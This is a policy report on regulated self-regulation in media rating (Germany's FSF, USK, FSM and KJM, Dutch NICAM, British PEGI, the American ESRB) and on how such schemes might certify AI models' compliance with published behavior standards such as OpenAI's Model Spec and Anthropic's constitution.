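# Regulated self-regulation as a model for certifying AI model behavior standards

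## What regulated self-regulation is, and what would be certified in AI

Regulated self-regulation, also called co-regulation, is self-regulation by private bodies within a legal framework. A private organization, often founded or funded by an industry, writes or applies a standard and certifies which products or firms meet it. The state recognizes that organization, supervises it and can step in when it fails. Governments have used such schemes for decades in film, television, games and online services, and since 2025 lawmakers have proposed or enacted related ones for artificial intelligence. It is less obvious what a certifier would certify in AI than in film, because an examiner can watch a whole film, while an AI model produces a new answer for every user.

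German television is an example of the older kind. In 2003 the German states brought in a treaty to protect minors in broadcasting and online media. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Study on Co-Regulation Measures in the Media Sector* (2006), a draft that the Hamburg media research institute wrote for the European Commission, describes how the system worked. A state commission recognized a private body, the FSF (Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Fernsehen, the television industry's voluntary self-regulation organization). Broadcasters submitted programs to the FSF for rating before airing them. The state media authorities could punish a broadcaster that followed the rating only if the FSF had overstepped its discretion. The commission could withdraw its recognition of the FSF if the FSF's decisions departed from the treaty.

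The FSF is a certifying body, a private organization that checks a product or a firm against a standard and issues a rating, seal or certificate. Recognition is the state's formal approval of such a body. Statutes also call it accreditation, designation or licensing, and the Hans-Bredow-Institut, writing in English about the German scheme, a little confusingly calls it certification. The supervising authority is the public body that grants recognition, reviews the certifier's work and can overrule or replace it. A safe harbor is the protection the broadcaster gains by following the rating. The state backstop is the state's power to act when the private scheme fails.

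These links vary a good deal in strength. In French television advertising, a private bureau screened commercials before broadcast, but the state regulator checked them again afterward and did not have to follow the bureau's opinion. A broadcaster that ran a cleared commercial could still face a sanction. The German arrangement gives firms a strong reason to submit their programs, but much depends on the decision to recognize a certifier, because a lax certifier, once recognized, shields lax firms. The French arrangement guards better against a lax certifier but makes the certifier's approval less valuable to firms.

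### Where the term comes from

Schulz and Held (2002), in *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens*, a study for the German federal government, define regulated self-regulation as self-regulation that fits into a framework set by the state or rests on a legal basis. They credit the jurist Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem with bringing the term into German legal scholarship, citing writings from the mid-1990s. He argued that the state should move away from commanding and toward steering processes already going on in society. The term has since spread from administrative law to political science and sociology, and Collin and Duve (2015), in *Regulated self-regulation from a legal historical perspective*, apply it to legal history as well.

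Some writers distinguish regulated self-regulation from co-regulation. Marcelino Oreja, the European commissioner for audiovisual policy in the late 1990s, used "co-regulation" for closer joint work between public and private actors, and "regulated self-regulation" for arrangements in which each side handles its own stage. This distinction never became standard, and most of the literature treats the two as closely related. This report uses the terms as synonyms.

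The case for regulated self-regulation began with complaints about direct rules, which the state itself writes and enforces. *Regulated Self-Regulation as a Form of Modern Government*, the English interim report by Schulz and Held (2001), collected the main ones. Firms resist rules that ignore their interests. Regulators know less than the firms they regulate, and the gap is growing. Companies can move to a friendlier jurisdiction, and no law can order anyone to show initiative. These complaints are also common in AI policy. But they don't show that delegation works better, and Schulz and Held conceded that nobody yet had a theory legislators could use to decide which approach suits which problem.

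Voluntarism is the opposite pole from direct rules. Firms adopt promises or codes with no legal duty and no state supervision. Prosser (2008), in *Self-regulation, Co-regulation and the Audio-Visual Media Services Directive*, doubts that either pole exists in practice. The British press, a standard example of self-regulation, worked under some of the strictest defamation laws in the Western world, and regulators who nominally issue commands spend much of their time negotiating how to apply them. Prosser argues that real regimes are mixtures along a continuum, and that asking how a given mixture performs is more useful than arguing over labels. That seems right, though the poles are still useful for describing which way a scheme leans.

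Prosser also distinguishes two motives for delegating, which lead to different views of how much supervision is proper. One is respect for private autonomy, which implies that the state should interfere as little as it can. Someone with this motive will see a supervising authority as an intrusion. The other motive is better regulation. Here the state delegates some of its authority to draw on the industry's knowledge, and may take that authority back, so supervision is a condition of the delegation.

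Delegation can also vary by task, and Schulz and Held distinguish writing rules from checking compliance with them. A private body may do both, or it may only check compliance with state-written norms, an arrangement German usage often calls *Selbstkontrolle*. The Hans-Bredow-Institut adds the reverse case, in which an industry writes a code and a public regulator enforces it. In British broadcast advertising, private and public bodies share the tasks. The Advertising Standards Authority, a private body, develops the content rules and gives broadcasters directions, while the communications regulator Ofcom can impose fines and withdraw licenses. The split matters in AI because companies have already written long documents about how their models should behave. A legislature could recognize those documents and delegate only the checking to someone else, or it could write a few clauses of its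 own.

### How to tell a real link from a loose one

The European Commission asked the Hans-Bredow-Institut which media schemes in EU member states counted as co-regulation. The institute set criteria for assessing about 70 systems that its correspondents had described and that might qualify. The private part of a system had to be an organization, set of rules or process with some permanence. It had to influence decisions and do more than advise, and the people bound by the rules had to run it at least in part. Four further criteria covered its connection to the state.

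| Criterion | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| The system serves public policy goals | Protection of minors, advertising rules, ethics rules | Measures that serve individual interests |
| A legal connection joins private and state regulation | A statute, a regulator's guideline, a contract | An informal agreement, a kind word in a minister's speech |
| The state leaves discretion to the private body | The body judges whether programs satisfy state rules; a statute refers to a private code and follows later changes to it | The state copies a code into law and later changes do not carry over |
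| The state uses resources to influence the outcome | Power, or money given as an incentive | Publicity, or money given with no regulatory aim |

The German television scheme meets all four. It protects minors, the treaty names the private bodies and their tasks, the FSF has discretion in its ratings, and the state uses its power to grant and revoke recognition. Hungary's Advertising Self-Regulatory Board fails because, although Hungarian law recognized the importance of industry self-regulation, no formal relationship linked the board to the state, and the state used no resources to influence what the board did. A scheme can also fail by being too close to the state. French broadcasters developed the *Signalétique*, a program classification system, but the state absorbed it into its own regulation so completely that the institute found no discretion left.

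One of the private-side requirements fits AI poorly. The institute counted bodies that an industry founds or funds and excluded measures by third parties such as campaign groups. Some AI schemes, among them the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in California law, depend on state-approved outside assessors, so "self-regulation" describes them only loosely. They still meet the institute's requirement where developers pay for the assessment, but they then share the main weakness of the media schemes, which is that the firm being examined pays the examiner.

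The institute noted that the test does not measure quality. A scheme can meet every criterion and still let harmful programs through.

### What an AI behavior standard is

A behavior standard is a written statement of what an AI model should and should not do, worded so that someone can test compliance. The two best-known candidates come from AI developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a constitution.

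OpenAI's Model Spec is written mainly for people (employees, users, researchers and policymakers), according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), whereas the primary audience of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is Claude itself. Anthropic also uses the constitution directly in training. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote it to favor reasoning from principles over rigid rules, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A certifier would probably find the hard constraints easier to work with than the principles, because two competent examiners can agree on whether a model helped with a weapon and still disagree about whether it showed good judgment.

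OpenAI says a good rule should let one reader write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader would recognize as clearly following or breaking the rule. This is close to what certification needs. Several clauses in the version of its rules published on October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) meet this standard because they include examples of compliant and violating answers.

One example is OpenAI's clause on self-harm, which says the model must not encourage or enable it. The model should tell the user that people and resources can help, and urge them to seek help immediately if the danger is imminent. This applies even if the user has not mentioned suicide but the context strongly suggests a risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has lost a job, cannot pay the rent, and asks where to buy rope. A reply that voices concern and points to a crisis line complies, but one that offers sympathy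 and then names some shops is a violation. The companion clause on mental health is stricter about how the model replies. When a user admits to suicidal thoughts, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model says it is not a therapist and gives a hotline number, so a tester who checked only for the number would wrongly pass that reply. Anthropic has a shorter clause with the same aim. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, Claude should direct the user to emergency services or give basic safety guidance when human life is at risk.

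A model can break the clause on legal, medical and financial advice by being too definitive or by withholding information. It should inform the user and add a short disclaimer, but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. If a user asks about dizziness on standing up, the model breaks the clause by flatly diagnosing orthostatic hypotension, but complies if it explains that the condition is a typical cause and says when to see a doctor. A model also breaks the clause if it answers a question about buying a stock with nothing but disclaimers, and certification that tested only for harm would miss this failure.

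Testing is harder because whether a reply complies can depend on context. OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. A reply that gently explores coincidence as an explanation complies. If the user adds that the experience is becoming stressful, OpenAI downgrades the same reply to "minor issues" because it overlooks the distress. Warning signs may also build up over many messages. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to read ordinary-looking requests in light of earlier signs of distress, and single-message tests cannot show whether that training worked.

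Whether a clause holds depends on its level of authority. OpenAI ranks its instructions in five levels. Nobody outside the company can override the "root" rules, which include the self-harm clause. The clause on professional advice is at the developer level, so a company that builds an application on the model can switch it off. A certificate could therefore cover root-level behavior wherever the model runs, but lower-level behavior only for a particular configuration.

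### From clauses to test results

OpenAI has tried to test its models against the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses. Each prompt comes with a short rubric describing what would count as compliance in that situation. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer counts as compliant only if the median is 6 or 7. OpenAI's older GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the comparison, complied on 87%.

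This is good evidence that people can make a long behavior standard measurable, but much weaker evidence that any model is safe on any one clause. The prompts cover simple everyday text conversations and leave out adversarial ones, and the total gives a clause on writing style the same weight as one on suicide. With 596 prompts for 225 clauses, each clause gets fewer than three on average. If a model broke a clause in one in a hundred such conversations, three independent prompts would expose it about 3% of the time. OpenAI also wrote the standard, the prompts and the rubrics, and supplied the grader.

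Guo and Wolfe note that the Spec alone should, in theory, be enough for the grader, yet adding rubrics made the grading more accurate. So the rubrics partly define what compliance means. A legislature that delegated only the checking of a behavior standard would in practice also delegate part of the rule-writing to whoever drafts the rubrics.

These documents also serve a different purpose from a certification standard. OpenAI writes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how its models behave. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution and commits to reporting departures, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models. A target is sensible for a company trying to improve a product, but a certification standard has to set a minimum. If its own author expects current models to miss it, certifiers would either fail every model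 or learn to pass models that don't comply. Someone would have to choose which clauses models must meet today and how often a model may break them.

They would also have to say which version of the Spec they meant. OpenAI revised it at least three times in about a year after October 2025. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, including that the model should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In August 2026 it clarified the guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). On October 29, 2026 it reorganized the document around five values, changed some defaults and retired most of the detailed style guidance (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The clauses above use the October 2025 wording, and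 a certificate issued against that wording would need to be reviewed by now even if the model had not changed.

Both documents are currently forms of voluntary self-regulation. The companies write them, interpret them, revise them when they like and grade their own models, and no public authority has a say in the result.

### Behavior, management systems and catastrophic risk

A behavior certificate would state that a given model responds as the standard requires in given situations. People often use "AI certification" to mean other things.

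In management-system certification, an auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, reviews its risks, keeps records and corrects faults. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, works this way. A company can earn such a certificate and still sell a model that tells the user in the rope example where to buy rope.

A certifier of catastrophic-risk procedures would examine how a developer measures dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it adds as they grow. OpenAI sets out these procedures in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, and describes the Model Spec as addressing the complementary question of how a model should behave across a wide range of situations. The two overlap somewhat, since refusing to help build a biological weapon is both a behavior and a safeguard. But a model's good conduct toward distressed users is no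 evidence that its developer would notice a dangerous new capability before release.

Even a certificate that covers only model behavior has to define the boundary between the model and the rest of the product. The Model Spec covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. OpenAI's protections for teenagers depend partly on software that estimates a user's age. A certifier who tested only the model could find that it treats a user identified as 15 as the standard requires, but would not learn how often the product mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult.

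### Six questions for any scheme

The formal criteria cannot separate good schemes from bad ones, so the comparison needs others. Four come from Ofcom's conditions for successful co-regulation, as Prosser reports them: independence, near-universal participation, openness to the public, and credible sanctions. Detecting failures and revising quickly matter more for AI models than for films, because a model's failures are scattered across millions of conversations and developers keep changing both the models and the standards.

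1. Does the scheme detect violations? A certifier may see only a handful of cases, or only those that the firm chose to submit.
2. Is the checker independent of the firms it checks? The danger is capture, in which a regulator or certifying body comes to serve those firms instead of the public. Ofcom wanted independent members to hold half to two-thirds of the seats on a co-regulatory body's board. Prosser warns that capture is hard to predict from the design alone, and that governments can capture a body too.
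3. Does it cover the whole market, including firms that would rather not join?
4. Can it update quickly enough to keep up with the product, without letting firms rewrite the standard whenever they fail it?
5. Is it publicly accountable? Outsiders need published reasons for decisions, a chance to comment on changes to the rules, and somewhere to appeal.
6. Does a failure have consequences, for the certifier as well as for the firm? Under the German treaty as it stood in 2006, the only sanction the state commission held against a certifying body was to revoke its recognition, a step so drastic that an authority might well hesitate to take it.

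## How recognized industry bodies rate films, television and games under state supervision

Germany has four main industry bodies that rate media to protect minors, and the state supervises them in two ways. State representatives take part in rating films and games, and the result counts as the state's own decision. For television and online media, the industry body decides alone, within a margin of judgment that the supervising authority has to respect. The two systems differ because the Bundestag's *Jugendschutzgesetz* (2002), the federal Youth Protection Act, covers films and games, while the sixteen states' *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2002), the treaty under which the television body FSF works, covers broadcasting and online content.

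| Body | What it rates | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| FSK, the film industry's body | Films for cinemas, discs and streaming | Takes part in the rating and adopts it |
| USK, the games industry's body | Computer and video games | Takes part in the rating and adopts it |
| FSF, the private broadcasters' body | Television programs | Reviews whether the FSF exceeded its margin of judgment |
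| FSM, the online industry's body | Online content of its members, youth-protection software | Reviews whether the FSM exceeded its margin of judgment |

In practice the fields overlap, because the FSK and the USK also run recognized arms for online content.

The KJM (Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz), a state commission, supervises the television and online bodies. Six of its ten members come from the state media authorities, which license and oversee private broadcasters. Those authorities also choose two specialists in technical youth protection, and the states' youth ministries send the remaining two. Nobody may give the members instructions, and employees of broadcasters or online providers cannot join. This part of the treaty does not cover the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF.

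### A game from submission to the shop

Since 2003, publishers in Germany have been able to distribute games to minors only after an examination, according to the guide *Youth Protection Act* by game, the country's games industry association. Adults may still buy unrated games. But the law treats an unrated disc like one for adults only, which bars it from kiosks and from mail order without an age check. Publishers therefore have a good reason to submit their games for examination.

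At the USK, a tester plays through each game and presents it to a panel of outside youth-protection experts. A permanent representative of the states takes part. The panel recommends one of five labels: no age restriction, 6, 12, 16, or no clearance for minors. The representative can adopt the recommendation as the official rating or object to it.

The rating provisions of the Bundestag's Youth Protection Act do not mention this representative. They allow the states' youth authorities to agree on a joint procedure that uses the examinations of industry-backed bodies. The agreement can provide that a body's rating counts as the rating of every state, unless a state decides otherwise for its own territory. The representative's seat also comes from that agreement. The states and the industry could therefore renegotiate the seat, which looks like the core of the design, without going back to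 parliament.

The panel considers whether the game is overly frightening or endorses violence. Since a 2021 reform, examiners can also consider risks in how people use a product, such as chat with strangers, in-game purchases, gambling-like mechanisms and features that encourage excessive play. This moves the rating partway from judging a finished work to judging a service, which is closer to what an AI certifier would have to do.

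The USK must refuse to label a game if it glorifies war, for instance, or if realistic and gratuitous violence dominates it. It must also refuse to label a game that belongs on the federal list of media harmful to young people. If it is unsure whether a game belongs there, it asks the federal review board that keeps the list. The board normally sits with twelve members and needs a two-thirds majority to add a title.

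A publisher that wants a lower rating can appeal to a new panel, and so can the states' representative if the rating seems too low. Further appeals are possible within the USK. Because the label is legally a decision of the state, the publisher can also challenge it in an administrative court.

Once the game has its label, shops may supply it only to customers of the right age. The label also prevents the federal board from putting the game on its list. Even an adults-only label is therefore useful to the publisher, because a listing bans public advertising and most mail order, which hurts sales far more. If the USK is too lenient, its mistake also binds the federal board, although a representative of the states was present and could have objected.

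The state has a smaller part in rating films and games online. Film and game platforms with at least a million users in Germany must show an age label, which can come from a recognized body without the states' representative, or from the platform's own youth-protection officer if a recognized body has certified that person. If neither has supplied a label, an approved automated system can generate one. The Bundestag probably had little choice, given how many titles a large platform carries, but a platform's own employee may now do the rating that a panel with a state representative does for discs.

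These rules are stable for now. IHK München's *Auszug aus dem Jugendschutzgesetz* (2024), an extract from the Act for businesses, lists a law of May 6, 2024 as the latest amendment. That law adapted German statutes to the EU's Digital Services Act and left the joint rating procedure in place. The Bundestag's *Altersgrenzen im Jugendschutzgesetz* (2026), a parliamentary news item from September, reports that the federal government sees no need to reform the Act's age ratings.

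### A television film and the margin of judgment

Under the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, an FSK rating of 16 creates a presumption that a film could harm viewers under 16, and channels may show such films only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (Films unsuitable for any minor have to wait until 11 p.m.) The FSF can lift the presumption, and the treaty gives ratings more than ten years old as the main reason for doing so. For example, a private channel could submit a film that the FSK rated 16 some fifteen years ago and ask to show it at 8:15 p.m. FSF examiners watch the film and may allow the earlier slot, allow it with cuts, or refuse.

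Suppose they allow it, the film airs, and a state media authority sends the case to the KJM. The KJM must then open a review. A small committee can decide the case if it is unanimous. Otherwise the full commission votes and must give reasons. If the channel shows that it submitted the film before broadcasting it and followed the FSF's conditions, the KJM may act against the channel only if the FSF exceeded the legal limits of its margin of judgment, regardless of whether the KJM's members would have chosen 10 p.m. themselves.

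The treaty does not define those limits. The term comes from German administrative law, where courts leave certain evaluations, such as examination grades, to the authority that made them. A court will still step in if the authority got the facts wrong, broke its own procedure, ignored accepted standards or considered irrelevant factors. Youth protection is unusual because a public authority must show this deference to a private body.

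If the FSF's examiners watched the wrong cut of the film, the KJM could intervene. If they watched the right one and decided that 13-year-olds would recognize its violence as unreal, the KJM would probably have to accept that judgment even if it disagreed. If the channel never submitted the film, the KJM could judge the broadcast afresh, and the channel would risk a fine of up to €500,000. For live programs, which nobody can submit in advance, the KJM must first put the case to the FSF and then respect the same margin of judgment.

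An FSF decision also doesn't protect a broadcaster that shows content the treaty bans outright, such as Nazi propaganda, incitement to hatred and sexual depictions of children. Schulz and Held trace this limit to the German constitution, which they say does not allow the state to leave programs to self-regulation if human dignity or the protection of minors requires a complete ban. At the other extreme, the state may not regulate questions of taste in television, so only voluntary self-regulation can deal with them. Regulated self-regulation is an option for the matters in between, where the legislature may act but doesn't have to.

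### Online, membership is enough

An online company gets similar protection without submitting anything in advance. It only has to join a recognized body such as the FSM, or accept its rules. If the KJM then suspects a violation, it must refer the case to the FSM first, and it may act only if the FSM's decision, or its failure to decide, exceeded its margin of judgment. Jugendschutz.net, a public office that monitors the internet for violations, also sends its notices about members to the body first. The body then has one week to open a case.

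The *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* requires authorities that accuse a company of a violation to point out that the company could join one of these bodies and what legal advantages it would gain.

The FSM's version is the closest German parallel to certifying an AI developer, since no examiner can review all of an online service or all of an AI model's behavior. It is weaker than the version for broadcasters, because a broadcaster is protected for a particular film that somebody has watched, while an FSM member is protected for pages that perhaps nobody at the FSM has opened.

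A 2019 dispute tested how much control the KJM still has. German providers can meet their duties by labeling content so that filtering software on a child's device can block it, but only if a recognized body has judged the software suitable. The FSM had approved a program called JusProg. The KJM declared the approval void, largely because the program did not cover many of the devices that children use, particularly smartphones. This objection was reasonable, but a Berlin court suspended the KJM's decision in interim proceedings. A single case proves little, but this one suggests that a supervising authority that can correct only clear excesses will sometimes lose even when it is right on the substance.

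### Gaining and losing recognition

Under the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, the KJM has to recognize any body that meets six conditions:

- Its examiners are independent and competent, and some come from social groups concerned with protecting minors.
- A large number of providers secure its funding.
- Its guidelines for examiners are capable of protecting minors effectively.
- Its rules of procedure settle what it reviews, what broadcasters must submit and what sanctions it can impose, and they let youth welfare organizations ask for a review.
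- It hears the firms concerned and gives written reasons.
- It has a complaints office.

The funding condition, which makes a body less dependent on any one client, would be hard to copy in AI. Dozens of broadcasters and thousands of websites can satisfy it, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. A certifier that lost one as a client might lose a large part of its income.

The independence condition covers the examiners but not the board that appoints and pays them, which is where Ofcom wanted the independent members. Because the KJM cannot turn away a qualified applicant, two bodies may end up competing for the same firms. The treaty requires only that they coordinate how they apply the rules.

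In 2006, the KJM could sanction a lax body only by revoking its recognition. It can now also object to a single decision and demand that the body annul it, order a body to perform neglected duties, and attach conditions to its recognition or revoke part of it. If a body wrongly approves a filtering program, the KJM has three months to void the approval. The treaty still provides no fine for a body whose ratings are too lenient.

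### The 2025 reform

The current text of the treaty dates from December 1, 2025. Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, describes the core of the reform as youth protection that parents can easily set up on the devices their children use. Once a parent enters an age, the operating system must block apps rated for older users unless the parent allows them individually.

There are too many apps for panels to examine, so app stores must label them with an automated rating system that belongs to a recognized body and has the KJM's approval. These systems typically rely on a questionnaire that the developer fills in. The states apparently trust them less than human raters. An earlier rating by a recognized body can displace the presumption created by an official film label, but not if the rating came entirely from an automated system. Anyone planning to have one AI model grade another might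 consider a similar rule, using automated grades to handle large volumes and human judgment where legal protection depends on the result.

The makers of operating systems certify themselves. They file a declaration of conformity with the KJM, which publishes it. Violations of most of the device rules can bring fines of up to €2 million. The duties begin a year after the KJM names the operating systems they apply to, and the treaty gave it until December 2026 to do so for the first time. Products already in a production cycle can have up to three years.

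The German scheme also covers less of the internet than its wording suggests, because the treaty does not apply where the EU's Digital Services Act governs an intermediary such as a social network. More regulation may move to the European level. According to the German federal government's October 2026 key points on youth media protection (Bundesregierung, 2026), the European Commission proposed an EU Kids Act in September that would harmonize the protection of minors online and also cover games.

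### Dutch and British variants

Dutch broadcasters and distributors rate their own films and programs. NICAM, the Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media, trains their staff to fill in a questionnaire about each title's content, and software turns the answers into an age label and symbols for elements such as violence and fear. NICAM checks ratings, hears complaints and can impose fines, while the Dutch Media Authority supervises how well NICAM does this. Joining a recognized body is formally voluntary, but Dutch media law bars a broadcaster from showing programs harmful to children under 16 unless it has done so.

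A questionnaire is cheap, and it makes similar films likely to get similar labels. But an employee of the firm supplies the answers, and if that person understates the violence in a film, the label will be wrong even if the software works correctly.

Britain uses criminal law to enforce PEGI, a rating system that the European games industry introduced in 2003. Under an amendment to the Video Recordings Act, since July 2012 a shop commits an offense if it sells a disc rated PEGI 12, 16 or 18 to a customer below that age. A private organization, now called the Games Rating Authority, applies the PEGI criteria under government designation. It can refuse a game a certificate, as it did with *Omega Labyrinth Z* in 2018, which makes the game illegal to supply on disc. The German USK cannot keep a lawful game from adults in this way. The British statute does not cover downloads, so enforcement of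 PEGI ratings online depends on each store's own rules.

### Why free-speech law favors private raters

The German constitution forbids censorship, which the Federal Constitutional Court understands as a requirement to obtain official approval before publication. But it also allows laws to limit free expression to protect young people, as Bavaria's youth office notes (Bayerisches Landesjugendamt, 2022). The state may therefore restrict what children see on television, but officials may not preview programs and decide which ones can air. A private body can preview them, and the KJM, which is independent of the government, becomes involved only afterward.

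This explains the television design well but the games design less well, because the states' representative sits on a panel that examines games before release. The usual answer is that a rating restricts only sales to minors, so adults can still buy. That seems sufficient for Germany, but it would not cover the British power to refuse a certificate.

Critics can also object that delegation merely hides state control, since a channel "voluntarily" submits its film to a state-approved body for fear of a fine. The objection has some force. If a recognized body began to enforce good taste, it would be using authority that comes from the state in a field that Schulz and Held describe as closed to the state. The model respects free speech only as long as the body keeps to matters that the legislature could have regulated itself.

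American law leaves little room for state-supervised self-regulation. The games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games and a bill to create a federal ratings commission. No statute recognizes its ratings, and no agency can overrule them. They work because console makers and large retailers insist on them, and because the ESRB can fine publishers that hide content.

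California tried to regulate game sales directly with a 2005 law that made it illegal to sell or rent certain violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that games are protected speech and that the state has no special power to shield minors from violence, as it has with sexual material. California therefore had to prove a compelling need, but it could not show that violent games harm children, since its studies found correlations at best. Scalia added that the ESRB's system already helped parents, and that closing the modest gap it left was not a compelling interest. Two of the seven justices, Alito and Roberts, objected only that the law was too vague, and left open whether a better one might survive.

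Minnesota had tried to enforce the private ratings with a 2006 law that fined minors $25 for buying or renting games the ESRB had rated for older players. A federal appeals court blocked that law too, in 2008, because the state had no better proof of harm. Because the American cases make it risky to attach legal penalties to private ratings, they support ratings that the state leaves alone and don't really support regulated self-regulation.

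Courts have not settled how much of this applies to AI models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other courts do protect it, the outcome may differ between clauses of a behavior standard. A rule that a model must not encourage a suicidal user to buy rope resembles a product safety rule, and the state could probably show a stronger interest than California did. A rule about how a model should discuss abortion or immigration would face the full free-speech objection, as would a state-recognized certifier that tested for it.

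The ban on prior approval is harder to apply to AI. Testing a model before release is easier to defend than previewing films, because the examiner samples how the model tends to behave, whereas a censor reviews a finished work. But a state that decided which opinions a model may express to hundreds of millions of people would do much of what bans on censorship are meant to prevent, even if no particular text needed approval. The German division of subjects looks like a sensible starting point: direct rules for a few grave dangers, supervised certification for contestable questions of harm, and no state involvement in a model's opinions or taste.

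### What the evaluations found

The Hans-Bredow-Institut's 2006 study also assessed the effects of co-regulation, using documents and a survey of experts, and its results were favorable, with conditions. It recommended the protection of minors and the content of advertising as suitable fields for co-regulation. Its conditions for success included incentives for the industry to cooperate, a clear legal basis and a clear division of work between the private and public sides. It also recommended that governments evaluate their schemes.

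The Hans-Bredow-Institut acknowledged that it could not carry out a fully empirical assessment, because goals such as protecting minors are too complex and its research capacity was limited. Its survey is good evidence of whether the people involved accept a scheme and find it workable, but poor evidence of what children end up watching. Opinions were already divided before the survey. According to the institute, industry bodies feared that the state would take control of them, while regulators and watchdogs feared that the industry could not be trusted to police itself.

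In 2007 the institute completed an evaluation of the German system for the federal and state governments. The institute found that the model introduced in 2003 had broadly worked, and it mostly recommended improvements in how the parties carried it out. Filtering software was a weak point. The law had relied on it from the start, but the KJM did not recognize a program until 2012.

Wolfgang Schulz, who led the 2006 evaluation, had recommended tools for regulated self-regulation to the federal government in 2002, together with Thorsten Held. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a second evaluator with no stake in the concept would have been useful. Criminologists at an institute in Hanover provided a similar check for games in the same year. They had violent games played through again and judged many of the USK's ratings too low. The USK disagreed, and there was no measurement of actual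 harm to players to settle the matter.

The legal texts define when the KJM may overrule an industry body, but not how often it should need to. If it rarely does, that could mean the body is careful, the KJM is deferential, or the margin of judgment is so wide that poor decisions fall inside it. The margin also makes failures harder to count, because a rating that the KJM considers wrong but defensible is lawful.

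The *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* now requires the states to evaluate it from late 2028, three years after it took effect. The evaluation must cover the new device settings and content labels, but the treaty does not require the states to examine how well the FSF and the FSM rate content.

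## What theory predicts about private certifiers and capture

The German rules establish when a state authority may overrule an industry body, but they can't determine whether that body will be strict when strictness costs it money. Scholars who favor delegation stress that a private inspector can see much more than an official, while critics stress who pays the inspector. Both arguments have merit, and simple arithmetic shows what determines which one prevails in a given scheme.

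### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that governments will never be able to pay for enough inspectors. In 1968 the American securities dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members, while the following year the federal regulator inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. Braithwaite also visited a drug factory whose American parent company inspected it twice a year, usually sending three inspectors who came unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

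Company inspectors can also use methods that officials can't. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who measured a drug at 80% of its proper strength would assume an error and record 100%. The manager slipped weak samples into the tests to see whether anyone reported them. An AI developer could plant a faulty model among those its testers examine, but an outside certifier would need the developer's help to do the same.

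Companies that can find violations may still prefer not to act on them. Braithwaite thought that purely voluntary programs fix whatever is cheap to fix and mostly ignore the rest. The alternative was enforced self-regulation, which works like this:

1. Each company writes rules suited to its own business.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back, after outside groups have had a chance to comment. It must reject rules that fall below the legislature's minimum standards.
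3. The company sets up an independent compliance group, which does most of the inspecting.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. Keeping quiet is a crime.
5. Breaking the approved rules is an offense.
6. Government inspectors audit the compliance group. They keep some direct inspections, mainly for firms too small to have such a group.

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken only the first step, which is writing detailed rules for their models. No regulator has approved those rules, and no compliance director has to report when managers overrule a safety team on a clause about self-harm.

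Braithwaite conceded that nobody could fully guarantee the compliance group's independence. Managers who can't fire its members can still refuse their travel requests and give them bad offices. Some American drug companies limited this pressure by letting only the president overrule a decision to reject a batch, and only in writing, which few presidents would do for the sake of one batch.

The evidence came from interviews with more than 200 senior executives, and Braithwaite reported that compliance groups often won their internal battles. This shows that independence inside a firm is possible, but not how common it is, since executives have reason to describe their controls favorably. Drug makers also fear injured customers, because doctors can sometimes trace an injury to a bad batch. It is harder to trace a user's death to a chatbot's answer, so an AI company's president may see less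 risk in overruling the testers.

### Escalating sanctions and a third seat at the table

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommended that a regulator cooperate with firms at first, punish a firm that cheats, and forgive it once it complies again.

They built on a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory and a pollution regulator each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, the factory finds a clever way to remove 100 tons of sulfur for $2 million. If the factory cheats a trusting regulator, it removes 50 tons for $1 million. If the factory cooperates but the regulator then insists on the letter of the rules, the factory removes 125 tons for $4 million. If neither cooperates, it removes 75 tons for $3 million. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. Cooperation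 can last only if the two keep meeting and each can punish the other's bad faith.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions to make the threat of punishment believable. The regulator does most of its work at the base, by persuasion, and firms listen because they know harsher sanctions can follow. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes. At the top of the pyramid, it suspends the firm's license and finally revokes it.

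A regulator that can only revoke licenses has less power than it appears to. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that a regulator can realistically do it only in extreme cases, and the station knows this. The German state commission was in much the same position toward the FSF in 2006, before the states gave the commission some milder sanctions.

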